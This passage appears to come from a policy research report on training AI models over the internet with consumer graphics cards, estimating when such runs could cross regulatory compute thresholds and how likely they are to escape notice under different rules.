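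Another internet run, Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience, went much worse. The model had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens when Lidin and colleagues tested it. By the usual formula, that training took 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. Yet it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 per cent, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to a model's quality if the training went badly.

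#### Orion-100B and the search for something larger

Orion-100B is the largest of these models by parameters, but its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training after about two days because of the cost. The run used less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's training compute, far too little to produce a useful model.

The run is still relevant to the memory problem, because Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages and gave each machine just one A100. Three machines worked on each stage. Utilisation averaged about 31 per cent during training, and Cruz estimates that the system trained about 65 per cent as fast as it would have with fast local connections. These are the company's own figures, and they exclude the roughly 22 minutes spent synchronising the copies after every 100 minutes of training.

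The machines were also in five US data centres. Their median upload speed was 856 megabits per second, about 14 times the typical home speed in Epoch AI's calculation. Macrocosmos plans to add gaming cards only after it has shown that the system works with mixed hardware and untrusted contributors.

No public training run over the internet since July 2026 appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. University researchers are still working on much smaller models. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an October survey, the largest test trained a 1-billion-parameter model across several campuses. The survey lists remaining practical difficulties, including incompatible software, connections that fail mid-transfer, and firewalls that block incoming traffic.

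Firewalls are a particular problem for a system like Agora, whose contributors have to open a network port so that other machines can reach them. Covenant-72B's contributors avoided direct connections by uploading their updates to cloud storage for others to download. This makes it easier to take part, but the run depends on a storage company.

All these projects are public. Their organisers advertise for contributors or publish their results. Pluralis showed its run on a live dashboard, and kept accounts for its contributors and a record of which machines took part. The projects show that training over the internet is feasible, but not whether anyone could do it secretly.

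### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them.

Generating answers is inference, so a machine that only generates answers needs much less memory than one that trains, and it needs no data from the other machines generating answers. It downloads the current model and sends back text, and sending the text uses very little bandwidth.

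Miahi reports in *RL Post-Training on Macs* that generating answers often takes more than 90 per cent of a reinforcement learning run's time. Generation can account for a much smaller share of the run's FLOP, because the chip spends most of that time reading the model's weights from memory.

INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralized training run of this kind that Epoch AI had found by December 2025. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating answers did about four times as much computation as those updating the model, partly because the system discarded groups in which every answer got the same score, since the model could learn nothing from them.

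The computers generating answers did not wait for each new version of the model. In such systems, they often use a version that is two to five training steps old, so they can keep working while updates are sent. But the answers then come from an older version than the one being trained, and training can become unstable if the two differ too much.

A newer run from Pluralis trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research papers. All the answers came from consumer machines, fourteen Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto, while a single B200 did the training. The model's success rate on questions kept out of training rose from 29 to 63 per cent.

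The trainer sent each Mac only the values that had changed since the previous version of the model. This was about 90 MB, which takes about seven seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. The whole model was 9 GB and would have taken 12 minutes, longer than the ten minutes or so between versions. Few values changed because the Macs stored each parameter as an 8-bit number, and most training updates were too small to change the rounded value. The compression didn't reduce accuracy, because each Mac ended up with exactly the same numbers as it would have from a full download.

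One of the machines was Miahi's own MacBook, which had only 18 GB of memory and remained usable for other work during the run. No Mac had to accept an incoming connection, because all data passed through cloud storage. The Macs could join, leave or crash without stopping the others.

The central B200 chip limited the size of the run, because 14 Macs already produced as much text as it could use. A larger run would need more data-centre chips for training as well as more consumer machines to generate text. INTELLECT-2 and the Mac run also each started with a model that another company had already trained, so they avoided the initial training, which is the hardest part to spread over home connections.

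## What the cases share and where they differ

Gaming cards were helping to train a language model over the internet by May 2026, about three and a half years after the older of the two cards, the RTX 4090, went on sale. Most earlier cases of repurposing happened faster. In the table below, "first serious use" means work that people wanted for its results, and "use at scale" means at least 1,000 devices working together. For Chinese AI servers, reports give only total purchases, so the table uses those. Lags are in brackets, and "by" marks an upper limit.

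| Hardware and new use | On sale | First serious use | Use at scale | Price or access advantage | Main bottleneck | Maker's response | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs in clusters | Pentium Pro, Nov 1995 | 1996–97 (about 1 year) | By 2003 (8 years) | Commercial machines cost 8 to 12 times as much | Slow network | Sold ready-made clusters | US raised export thresholds |
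| PlayStation 3 for science | Nov 2006 | 2007 (about 1 year) | Sept 2007 in homes (10 months); 2010 in one cluster (4 years) | Equivalent system cost 10 to 20 times as much | Small memory, difficult programming | Removed Linux, 2009–10 | None; US Air Force bought about 1,760 |
| Gaming cards for neural networks | GTX 280, June 2008 | June 2009 (1 year) | Not reached in one known run | Up to 72 times as fast as a PC processor | Software, then memory | Encouraged it, then barred data-centre use in 2017 | None at the time |
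| Gaming cards for Ethereum mining | Before Ethereum began in July 2015 | 2015 (immediate) | By 2017 (2 years after Ethereum began) | Specialised machines were little better | Income from mining | Mining limiter, 2021 | China banned mining, 2021 |
| Gaming cards in Chinese AI servers | RTX 4090, Oct 2022 | Late 2023 (1 year) | By 2026 (4 years) | Better chips barred or scarce | Memory and supply | Slower models for China | US restricted the fastest cards |
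| Gaming cards training over the internet | RTX 4090, Oct 2022 | By May 2026 (3.6 years) | Not reached; about 60 machines at a time | Contributors bring their own cards | Home connections and memory | None known | None aimed at it |

### How long repurposing took

In five of the six cases, serious use began within about a year. Training over the internet took longer because its organisers were waiting for new training methods, not for better cards. The lags to use at scale vary much more, from ten months to eight years, and two cases have not reached that stage. Virginia Tech turned new Power Macs into a supercomputer in three months, although that lag is measured to a speed test rather than a scientific result.

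These lags depend heavily on the date they are measured from. IBM launched its first PC in 1981, about 15 years before Loki simulated galaxies. Programmable graphics chips were on sale for eight years before anyone reported large gains from training neural networks on them. The lags were long when a whole type of hardware was being put to a new use, and short when a new model could run existing software. Next year's gaming card will be able to run this year's training programs on the day it goes on sale, so the short lags are the better guide to how soon people will start training on it.

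The 1995 export control study assumed that a computer would be beyond control two years after its launch. That is close to these lags, but the study was estimating when manufacturers would lose track of their machines. Nobody has ever kept track of gaming cards, so the only lag that matters for them is the time it takes to put them to use.

### Can six cases support a base rate?

Four of the six cases reached use at scale, but this proportion overstates the chance that cheap hardware will do so, because these cases are well known for the remarkable things people did with the hardware. Adding three failures, the PlayStation 2, the Xbox 360 and the smartphone, would lower the proportion to four in nine, and a longer search would lower it further. The true rate can't be calculated because no one has a complete list of devices that people could have repurposed.

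The cases are also not independent. Four involve gaming cards, mostly Nvidia's, and each later group of users could build on earlier groups' software. A secret project that succeeded would be missing from the table, which would make repurposing look rarer than it is.

The lags are more useful than the success rate because they at least show how quickly repurposing can happen. They probably make repurposing look faster than it is, since an attempt that will succeed after ten years may still look like a failure after five.

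### Phones and the Xbox 360

Manufacturers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, far more than any gaming card or console. Universities have built small clusters from old phones, and Folding@home once had an Android app, but phones have never become an important source of scientific computing.

Phones are poor value for AI training. If a phone's graphics unit can perform 5 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, 42 phones would match one RTX 5090. At $500 each, they would cost $21,000, more than twice the card's inflated price in October 2026. Much of that money would pay for screens, cameras and batteries. Phones also have no fan, so they soon slow down under heavy work.

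The Xbox 360 is a closer comparison because it resembled the PlayStation 3 in price, speed and memory. Microsoft released it in November 2005, a year before Sony's console, and sold more than 80 million. But it ran only programs that Microsoft had approved. Hackers got Linux working on some early consoles, yet no laboratory built a large cluster of Xbox 360s. The most obvious explanation is that only Sony let owners install Linux, though the consoles also differed in other ways, including their processors.

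### Four conditions for use in quantity

People seem to repurpose consumer hardware in large numbers when four conditions hold: the hardware is much cheaper or much easier to get than the alternatives, software makes it usable, the task tolerates its slow links and small memory, and the supply is steady and the maker does not cut it off.

The price advantage in the early cases was around tenfold or more. The RTX 5090's advantage over the H100 was much smaller even at launch, so an American developer has much less reason to use gaming cards than the Air Force had to buy consoles. Chinese companies buy them anyway because they cannot freely buy anything better. Lack of access can therefore lead buyers to consumer hardware even when it isn't much cheaper, and an export rule that effectively restricts data-centre chips makes gaming cards more attractive.

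Where good software already existed, as it did for Virginia Tech, it shortened the lag. The Xbox 360 case suggests that cheap, fast hardware is not enough without usable software.

The Ethereum network is the clearest evidence that the usefulness of consumer hardware depends on the task. Its graphics cards were excellent for mining, but the same cards with the same owners could not have trained a large language model.

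Steady supply is different because a project can start without it. The Air Force's cluster ran on consoles bought before Sony removed Linux support. Supply limits how large a project can grow and how long it can last, but a single training run might need only one successful purchase.

These conditions fit the cases partly because they came from the cases. Phones and the Xbox 360 are a slightly fairer test, though still an easy one. The conditions also omit the need for someone to want the result enough to do the work. For several years, few researchers thought large neural networks were worth that effort.

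| Case | Condition missing longest | How long |
|---|---|---|
| PCs in clusters | Task suited to slow links | About two years for the first good matches; the fastest clusters still need special networks |
| PlayStation 3 | Steady supply | From 2010 onwards |
| Neural networks | Software | Nearly seven years, from floating-point pixel shaders in 2002 to fast training in 2009 |
| Ethereum mining | Price advantage | About a year and a half, until the coin's price rose sharply in 2017 |
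| Chinese AI servers | Steady supply | Still missing in late 2026 |
| Internet training | Task suited to slow links and small memory | Still partly missing |

Software was the last missing piece in only one of the six cases. Faster software development would have brought neural networks to gaming cards sooner, but it would have done little to improve the Air Force's supply of consoles.

### Whether AI agents shorten the software delay

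Two factoring records from September 2026 suggest that AI coding agents can now quickly adapt complicated programs to graphics processors. The work was neither AI training nor a test of consumer hardware.

RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can factor a number in the user's public key into its two primes. The company behind RSA published a series of such numbers as challenges. The largest that anyone had publicly factored by 2020 had 829 bits. Factoring it took about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors with the free program CADO-NFS, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

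The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* initially reported that Lu had apparently not used AI. Lu's technical account, published six days later, described a large role for Cognition's Devin agents. As kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises it, the agents helped to write and speed up GPU code for CADO-NFS, tune its settings and organise the computation. The mathematical method was not new. Lu estimated that the work cut the practical cost of sieving, the longest stage, about tenfold.

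Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again 16 days later. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, says he factored the 896-bit number with Claude. He too had used the AI to adapt existing software, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously over the ten days, compared with about 350 for Lu's computation, which took 4,900 GPU-days over about two weeks.

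The processors in both cases were probably data-centre chips. kjfriedo puts the cost of Lu's computation at about $414,000, or $3.50 per processor per hour, a plausible rent for a data-centre chip but much too high for a typical gaming card. Weis used idle processors (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Few hobbyists have hundreds of idle processors, and both men worked for AI companies.

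Factoring also suits scattered machines better than AI training does. In the sieving stage, which took more than three-quarters of Lu's processor time, computers search separate ranges for useful numbers and don't need to communicate with each other. The next stage combines the results in one matrix and needs much more memory and communication. If each of the matrix's 98.4 billion non-zero entries takes 4 bytes, storing them would require the memory of 13 RTX 5090s. When about 600 volunteers helped factor a smaller number over the internet in 1993 and 1994, they did only the sieving, and a supercomputer did the final stage.

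Smaller projects have used gaming cards directly. In *quadratic sieve*, a programmer is writing factoring code for an RTX 3050 with help from OpenAI's Codex and wants to see how large a number the card can factor in about a minute. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski factored 110- and 120-digit numbers on consumer hardware but used clusters of data-centre chips for 130 and 140 digits. Agents are also improving other numerical programs. According to *PRPLL NTT now supports both CUDA and OpenCL*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, George Woltman's team used Claude to make its software much faster.

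The time the agents saved is hard to estimate. The 16 days between the records do not measure how long either man spent on the software, and nobody gave the same task to a team without agents. The new processors also explain some of the improvement over 2020. Still, two people adapted a demanding program at almost the same time, after the previous record had stood for more than six years. Weis must have started his ten-day computation at about the time Lu published his account, so he probably did most of the programming without having read it.

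Agents probably cut the time to adapt a known method to a new card from years to months or less. AI training is a harder test because mistakes are less obvious. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but a fault in a training program may only make the model slightly worse, and the developers may not notice for days. The records also do not show that agents can invent a training method that needs less communication. For home cards, such a method would matter more than faster programming.

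### Makers' locks

Locks built into hardware have usually held better than locks added in software. Nvidia's mining limiter held for just over 14 months. Sony's removal of Linux had a more lasting effect on new clusters but came too late to prevent the first ones. Microsoft had restricted the Xbox 360 from the start, so there were never any clusters to preserve.

Nvidia's 2017 licence clause is still in force, but a contract mainly constrains companies that operate openly, such as Sakura, and the clause has not stopped the Chinese workshops.

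Limited memory and the lack of NVLink have been harder to overcome than software locks. The RTX 4090 went on sale without NVLink in 2022, and four years later large training runs still depend on data-centre chips. Once somebody breaks a software lock, anyone can download the workaround, whereas workshops have to add memory to cards one at a time.

Nvidia also has power over its customers through CUDA. Stapleton (2026) notes in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* that nearly all computing on graphics processors passes through CUDA and that most of it is closed. Nvidia could make gaming cards much less useful for AI by limiting what future versions of CUDA can run on them, but this would also hurt the students and small developers who learn on those cards. Stapleton has built independent tools that produce machine code for one Nvidia chip, the GB10. If others can do the same for gaming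 cards, Nvidia will have less control over how people use them.

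## Estimating when consumer hardware could cross a compute threshold

The amount of training that a group of cards can do depends on five quantities:

total FLOP = cards × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × efficiency of the distributed run × seconds

Efficiency here means the share of a well-connected cluster's output that remains when the cards work together over the internet. It is 1 for cards in one building with good links and lower for cards in separate homes.

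### How many cards a threshold takes

At 30 per cent utilisation for 180 days, one well-linked RTX 5090, with its peak of about 210 trillion FLOP/s, performs:

210 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 1 × 15.6 million seconds ≈ 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP

Roughly 10,000 cards would therefore reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws.

Pluralis-8B achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre, which is the best guide to the efficiency of scattered cards. Multiplying 30 per cent by 0.63 gives an overall utilisation of 19 per cent. Avraham and colleagues measured 19 to 22 per cent in the five stages that outside contributors could join, so the two assumptions are consistent with the one run that tested them. That run had about 100 machines, and utilisation might be lower with thousands.

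| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s, well linked | 1,020 | 10,200 | 102,000 |
| RTX 5090s in separate homes | 1,620 | 16,200 | 162,000 |
| Power draw of the home cards | 0.9 MW | 9.3 MW | 93 MW |
| Electricity they use in 180 days | 4 GWh | 40 GWh | 400 GWh |

The power figures exclude the rest of each PC. One card would use about 2,500 kilowatt-hours over the six months, roughly half of what an average American household uses in that time.

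A legal threshold counts every operation, whether or not it improves the model. Training many copies of a model wastes some operations because the copies drift apart when they rarely exchange results. If the 16,200 cards trained a model with 70 billion parameters and each copy filled 40 cards, there would be about 400 copies. Epoch AI calculated that efficiency falls by a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in copies, so 400 copies would waste about two-thirds of the compute. The group would have crossed the EU's threshold with a model no better than one a data centre could train with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

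A larger model would lose less, because each copy would occupy more cards, so there would be fewer copies. But Avraham and colleagues expect the number of copies to remain a constraint at any model size.

Companies can avoid this loss by paying for better links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. By contrast, a 10-gigabit business internet connection could exchange the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in one second. A very large distributed run can therefore still be visible, because its builders need permits for thousands of kilometres of cable.

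### How many cards exist

Sixteen thousand cards is a small fraction of annual sales. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 47 million desktop graphics cards a year at the height of the last mining boom. Sales in ordinary years are lower, and 35 million is a reasonable average.

Few of these cards have the 24 GB of memory that Pluralis required. Nvidia first offered that much in its GeForce range with the RTX 3090 in September 2020. At 35 million a year, manufacturers have sold about 210 million desktop cards since then. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so the share with at least 24 GB is a guess. If it is 2 to 5 per cent, that is 4 to 11 million cards. At an average of 120 trillion FLOP/s each, somewhat slower than an RTX 4090, their combined computing speed equals that of 0.5 to 1.3 million H100s.

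A training run of 10^25 FLOP on home hardware would need about 28,000 cards of this average speed, or 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of the total. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 3 to 7 per cent.

The other 200 million cards might add about 7 million H100-equivalents, if they all still work and each performs 35 trillion FLOP/s. A training method that ran well in 8 or 12 GB of memory would therefore enlarge the usable stock far more than several years of new cards would. Current PlayStation and Xbox consoles have at most 16 GB, shared between the processor and graphics unit. They run only programs that Sony or Microsoft has approved, so they add nothing to the stock unless somebody bypasses that restriction.

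Other computers have plenty of memory but compute slowly. Apple has sold a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory that its processor and graphics unit share, enough to train a model with about 30 billion parameters. But its graphics unit performs only around 30 trillion FLOP/s, so it would take seven of these expensive machines to match one RTX 5090. Such computers are better suited to generating answers for reinforcement learning, which is what the Macs in the Pluralis experiment did.

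These amounts are small compared with the stock of AI chips. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at the end of 2025. In November 2026 it reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 40 million. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the 24 GB gaming cards in the estimate above combined.

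About 2,200 well-linked H100s, or one in every 7,000 of the H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, could perform 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. Anyone who can rent or hide that many has little reason to recruit 16,000 households instead.

### How many cards anyone could gather

The Folding@home project suggests how much computing power people will pool. It reached its highest speed in 2020, when the pandemic brought in volunteers who wanted to help study the coronavirus. Epoch AI puts the peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s and calculates that a network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

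This reading is optimistic because it assumes that the volunteers sustain their best speed throughout and lose nothing to slow connections. If 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s is the machines' full speed, the 30 per cent utilisation and 63 per cent efficiency used above would yield only 7 × 10^24 FLOP after 180 days. But volunteers now own much faster cards. The largest volunteer project in history was therefore about the size needed to reach the EU's threshold, and it depended on a cause that millions of people cared about.

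People invest far more when they expect to profit. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining machines and sites at about $30 billion, by multiplying the network's hash rate by one mining company's costs. That would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But $30 billion is much too high as a ceiling for consumer hardware. It would buy 3.5 million RTX 5090s at October 2026 prices, and Nvidia has been unable to keep the card in stock. Bitcoin also pays miners automatically for each success, whereas people training a model would earn nothing until they finished it and found customers.

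Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that today's largest internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger. Combined with longer runs, this growth would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute. The range is wide because contributors might act like volunteers or like investors. The lower part of the range is more plausible for consumer cards, since an investor with billions of dollars would buy data-centre chips.

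### Crossing dates

If the largest run grows by a constant factor each year, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

years = ln(threshold ÷ largest run so far) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Among training runs with well-documented compute, Pluralis-8B is the largest that used a substantial share of gaming cards. By the usual formula, it used 2.58 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would be 388 times as large. If compute grows fivefold per year, reaching that size takes ln(388) ÷ ln(5), or 3.7 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The dates below count from June 2026, when the Pluralis-8B run ended.

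| Threshold | 20 times a year | 5 times a year | 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.5 years (late 2026) | 0.8 years (spring 2027) | 2.0 years (mid-2028) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 years (autumn 2027) | 2.3 years (autumn 2028) | 5.3 years (autumn 2031) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 years (mid-2028) | 3.7 years (early 2030) | 8.6 years (early 2035) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.8 years (spring 2029) | 5.1 years (summer 2031) | 11.9 years (spring 2038) |

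The crossing date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Using the higher total that Avraham and colleagues measured would bring every date forward by three months at most. Counting only gaming cards, which probably supplied about 13 per cent of the run's computing power, would have a larger effect, delaying every crossing by 0.7 years at twentyfold growth, 1.3 years at fivefold and 2.9 years at twofold.

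#### Testing the twentyfold trend

The fastest rate in the table comes from Epoch AI, which found that the largest decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The early projects were tiny demonstrations, and a run that needs a handful of machines is much easier to scale up 20-fold than one that needs thousands.

Growth has been slower since INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute in March 2026, a growth rate of about five times a year. No larger public run has followed, so the average over the two years to December 2026 is only 2.8 times a year. If compute had kept growing twentyfold a year, the largest training run over the internet would by now have used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 times as much as Covenant-72B. A single large run could restore the earlier trend, but growth of two to five times a year is a better basis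 for a forecast. At that rate, the first run of 10^25 FLOP on consumer hardware would come between early 2030 and early 2035.

Epoch AI's own figures also do not support twentyfold annual growth for long. It estimates that a network has room to grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and it expects fast growth to last another three to six years. At 20 times a year, a network would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Spreading the same growth over three to six years implies about four times a year.

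New hardware will provide little of the increase needed to reach 10^25 FLOP. The RTX 5090 is about 27 per cent faster than the RTX 4090, which came out 27 months earlier, a gain of about 11 per cent a year. Longer runs help more. Extending Pluralis-8B from 40 days to 180 would multiply its compute by 4.5, but the combined speed of its machines would still have to be 86 times as high. Almost all of that has to come from more cards. A 10^25 FLOP run on home computers would need 16,200 of the fastest gaming cards for six months, while Pluralis-8B received requests to join from computers at 612 internet addresses.

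Training runs that connect data-centre chips over the internet will probably cross the threshold first. If their compute grows fivefold a year from the level of Covenant-72B, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028, about two years before runs on consumer hardware would.

#### The moving frontier

Crossing a fixed threshold is much easier than catching up with the leading developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If the trend continues, the largest runs in 2030 will use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's, and tens of thousands of times as much as a 10^25 FLOP run on gaming cards.

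Epoch AI therefore judges that decentralised runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Even if they kept growing twentyfold a year, the trend it estimates, they would need five and a half years from December 2025 to catch up with a frontier growing fivefold a year. At the slower growth rates since INTELLECT-1, the gap would not close.

### Less compute for the same ability

A compute threshold can lose its purpose before anyone crosses it, because better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability while the number in the law stays the same. If the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2026, which is less than was used to train Covenant-72B.

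Published estimates of the speed of this progress range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Its own best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers the compute that later developers need to match an ability a leading model has already shown. Its forecast is a twentyfold fall over the next year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

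These high figures come from comparing released models, whose training compute is often uncertain. The comparisons also include gains from anything that helps a newer model, such as training on a stronger model's output. Controlled experiments show much slower progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are fixed.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They found that the two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covered only the initial training, and Patel and Han warn that careful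 data selection may matter less for large models.

The size of training runs may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the most important improvements help large runs far more than small ones. At 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested made training only about eight times as efficient. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 gives a gain of several thousandfold, but that figure is uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. If the pattern holds, a group that moves from small training runs at home to large ones gains efficiency as well as compute.

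#### What OpenAI's loss data add

The newest measurements come from OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the training loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss measures how badly each model predicted a sample of OpenAI's own code after initial training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

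This does not mean that training efficiency has improved seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI did not say how much it used. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was instead catching up after failing to scale up its initial training for about two years, by applying two years of research at once and using compute it already had. This fits the timing, but these data alone can't distinguish catching up from a lasting acceleration.

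Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

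*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much downloadable models improve when the quality of their initial training stays the same. Without better initial training, scores on a combined index of tests rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. This suggests that about half of recent progress comes from later training, which is the kind of work that scattered machines do best.

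#### The effect on the dates

Adding algorithmic progress to the crossing-date formula gives the time until a home run can match what 10^25 FLOP could achieve in mid-2026:

years = ln(threshold ÷ largest run so far) ÷ (ln(yearly growth) + ln(yearly fall in compute needed))

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Runs grow 5 times a year | Runs grow 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 years | 8.6 years |
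| 1.6 times | 2.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 3 times | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |

With a tenfold fall, home training runs would produce the ability around mid-2028 even if they only doubled in size each year. A run at that point would use about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The organisers of internet training runs have so far saved much less compute than the formula assumes. Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, a July 2023 model, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP instead of about 8.4 × 10^23. That is only 1.75 times less compute after nearly three years. Its developers were mainly testing a way to train over the internet, and a leading company's data and later training would probably have produced a better model from the same compute. The dates in the lower rows therefore apply to a group that has such data and skills, or that can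 train on a stronger model's answers.

### Three forecasts to the end of 2030

For an unnoticed run to happen, somebody must want to do it on consumer hardware, gather enough cards, link them well enough to finish, and avoid notice until the run ends. The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and each assumes that the previous steps have succeeded. A run counts if consumer hardware performs most of its operations, and it is unnoticed if the authority that enforces the relevant rule does not learn of it before it ends.

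| Condition and size of run | Motive | Assembly | Linking | Crossing by end of 2030 | Going unnoticed | Unnoticed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits, 10^25 FLOP | 40–70% | 20–45% | 60–85% | 5–27% | 2–10% | 0.1–3% |
| Tighter export controls, 10^25 FLOP | 50–80% | 35–60% | 60–85% | 11–41% | 10–30% | 1–12% |
| International cap, 10^25 FLOP | 25–60% | 10–35% | 40–75% | 1–16% | 10–35% | 0.1–6% |
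| International cap, 10^24 FLOP | 40–75% | 40–75% | 50–85% | 8–48% | 30–65% | 2–31% |

The ends of the combined ranges are unlikely because every estimate would have to be too high, or every estimate too low. Multiplying the midpoints puts the chance of an unnoticed crossing at about 1 per cent with no new limits and 4 per cent with tighter export controls. Under a cap, it is about 1 per cent for one size of run and 11 per cent for the other.

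#### No new limits

Companies such as Pluralis already want to train large models on other people's cards, so a serious attempt is quite likely. Gathering the cards would be harder. Contributors to a six-month run would each pay about $250 for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and could earn money by renting out their cards instead. Organisers can also accept data-centre chips, and the share of gaming cards in Pluralis-8B fell as the run went on.

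Developers are unlikely to train in secret, because training above the threshold is legal if they notify the European Commission, and a project that recruits thousands of strangers has to advertise. The forecast depends most on how much contributors earn compared with other uses of their graphics cards.

#### Tighter export controls

In this case the United States further restricts Chinese companies' access to data-centre chips, directly and by remote rental, while traders continue to bring gaming cards into China. This gives companies with large budgets a reason to train on gaming cards. Ten thousand well-linked RTX 5090s would be about 1 per cent of the gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies reportedly bought in one year. The buyers would put the cards in servers, which avoids slow home connections, but the cards' small memory would still limit training.

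American officials could easily miss such a run because it would take place abroad on cards that had passed through several dealers. Chinese authorities might know about it. A company that wants customers will usually announce its model but may not say which chips it used.

The supply of Chinese AI chips matters most here, as IAPS argued in 2024. If domestic production meets demand, Chinese companies will have little reason to use gaming cards. Companies also have less use for gaming cards if they can legally buy workstation cards with more memory.

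#### An international cap on training

Under a cap like the one in the MIRI treaty proposal, law-abiding projects would stop, and any others would have to work in secret. Without open recruitment, a run of 10^25 FLOP on home cards would be very difficult. A government that wanted to cheat could use hidden data-centre chips instead, since about 220 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 180 days. Consumer hardware would become attractive only if inspectors had found nearly all the data-centre chips.

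The proposal would ban training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. A run of that size needs about 1,600 consumer GPUs, which would draw less than a megawatt and cost about $14 million at October 2026 prices. A company or a wealthy individual could afford that, so the organisers would not need thousands of volunteers who might reveal the project. Keeping the software working for six months without outside help would be hard, though, and the constant communication between GPUs would leave traces that a cryptocurrency mining farm does not.

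The level of the cap is the most important input. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP raises the midpoint chance of an unnoticed violation about ninefold. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the cap has to fall just as fast to keep restricting models with that ability.

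## Which thresholds and tracking rules would fail first, and the proposed repairs

A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because officials must detect smaller groups of machines. How well they can do this depends on what information they get under a rule. The table lists five types of rule in roughly the order in which consumer hardware would make them ineffective.

| Rule | What officials learn | Consumer hardware left out | Scenario that breaks it |
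|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits by chip type | The speed of a listed chip and its foreign buyer | Games consoles and gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 | Tighter export controls |
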